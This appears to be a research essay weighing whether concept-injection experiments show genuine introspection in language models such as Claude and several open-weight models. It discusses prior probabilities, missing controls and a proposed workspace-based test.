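Shiller had made a related point in an earlier essay. A model trained to count the places where someone has copied the residual stream from one token to the next would probably learn to do this well, but there would be no reason to expect it to become good at reporting anything else about itself. If injection reports depend on a similarly narrow skill, they may be genuine in one setup and disappear in another. They would then be little evidence of whether the same model can report its uncertainty or its reasons for an answer.

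### How likely was introspection to begin with?

Shiller's first conclusion comes with the condition that we shouldn't assume current training is likely to produce introspection, and the argument depends heavily on that condition. Evidence that other factors can produce the same results reduces the support those results give to introspection, but it doesn't count directly against introspection. The conclusion a reader reaches therefore depends on how likely they thought introspection was beforehand.

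An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the observed results would occur with a probability of 60 percent if models introspect. If we think other factors would produce them only 10 percent of the time, the results multiply the odds of introspection by 6. If we then learn that other factors would produce them 50 percent of the time, the multiplier falls to 1.2:

| How often other factors would produce the results | Final probability, starting from 10% | Final probability, starting from 50% |
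|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 40% | 86% |
| 50% of the time | 12% | 55% |

In both columns, the discovery removes nearly all of the support, so someone who started out doubtful, or who thought introspection as likely as not, ends up close to where they started.

In the earlier essay, Shiller gave reasons to start out doubtful about introspection in models. During pre-training, a model predicts text written by people or other models, so understanding people should help it more than looking at its own activations. When developers then train it to be helpful and polite, it mainly needs to know what users like. Training on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers, is a more promising source of introspection, because introspection might help a model notice that an approach isn't working. But the model can often judge this by rereading what it has written, as it would judge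 someone else's work.

A reader replied that pre-training text contains many examples of people introspecting, and that if a model's processing were similar enough to a person's, introspecting might be the shortest way to imitate them. But the reader thought it more likely that pre-training teaches models only to act like someone introspecting, which would favour Shiller's position. The reader was less sure about reasoning models, which learn to notice when they are confused and should start again.

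A stronger reason to question the low starting point is that training can produce abilities nobody aimed for. OLMo began to distinguish injection trials from controls after preference training on ordinary subjects such as code and mathematics. Nobody would have predicted this by asking what each stage of training rewards, whether or not it counts as introspection. So the absence of an obvious benefit is a fairly weak reason to expect less introspection.

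How surprising introspection would be also depends on how it is defined. It would not be very surprising if training produced an anomaly detector that responds to the model's own activity, and Shiller finds something like this plausible. It would be much more surprising if training produced a model that represents a thought as its own. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from people having different abilities in mind.

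### Who has to show that Claude is different?

The best argument for Shiller's second conclusion is that the original headline result doesn't set Claude apart. At its best setting, Gemma 3 27B detected and named the concept in 22.3 percent of trials, with no false positives, which is about as good as Opus 4.1. If Gemma can reach that score without introspecting, then the same score from Claude isn't enough to establish introspection either. Any difference has to show up in the controls, and Lindsey's study lacks most of the ones that researchers have since developed:

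| Control | Result in open-weight models | In Lindsey's study of Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Logits on unrelated questions | Llama 8B moved as far toward "yes" as on the detection question | Written answers only |
| Asking about a concept other than the injected one | No significant difference in any of 14 models | Not tested |
| Asking whether another model received the injection | At many layers, "yes" about as often as for itself | Not tested |
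| Stopping the injection before the reply | Qwen 235B still detected it but named the concept far less often | Injection continued during the reply |
| Obsession prompt with no injection | Llama 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported a thought | Not tested |

All but the last of these require access to Claude's internals, which is a practical reason to put the burden on Anthropic, however likely one thinks introspection is. The company could meet it by publishing the results itself or by letting outside researchers run the controls.

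The open-weight results can't show that Claude fails these tests. They do show that a model can succeed on Lindsey's test for reasons other than the one he gives, which makes Claude's success less informative, but Claude may still succeed for the reason he gives. His results were "sensitive to post-training strategies", and Anthropic post-trains its models differently from the companies behind the open models. Claude also did best with injections about two thirds of the way through its layers, much later than Qwen 235B and Llama 405B. This may mean that Claude and the open models do the task differently, although the best layer could differ for many reasons.

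The demand also assumes that researchers have explained the open models' behaviour. Shiller says only that other factors can account for much of it. No one has explained why Gemma reports garlic in every trial and silk in none. If some of Gemma's detections turned out to be introspective, Anthropic wouldn't need to show that Claude differs from Gemma, and their similarity would strengthen the case for introspection in Claude.

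Anthropic had published relevant evidence before Shiller's post appeared. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* argues that models have a small set of representations that they can report, deliberately change and use in flexible reasoning, while most of their processing runs automatically. The idea comes from theories of human consciousness in which people can report only the small part of their brain activity that enters a shared workspace. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

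If this is right, introspection in Claude would be less surprising than it seems from the stages of training alone. In the earlier essay, Shiller used the same theory to explain that human introspection is fairly systematic because people can attend to whatever enters the workspace. A model with a workspace might have a similarly general ability. But a representation can be available for report without the model representing it as one of its own states. A model that names the most active concept in its prompt is using an available representation, and Singh and colleagues would want evidence of more than that before calling it introspection.

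Gurnee, Sofroniew and their co-authors could directly test whether detection depends on the workspace. They could inject the word-like part of a concept vector and the remainder separately and ask Lindsey's original question, this time without writing the claim of detection for the model. If Claude detected the word-like part but not an equally strong remainder, its "yes" would depend on the representations it can report. If it detected both equally well, or mainly the remainder, a general disturbance or a separate anomaly detector would better explain its answers.
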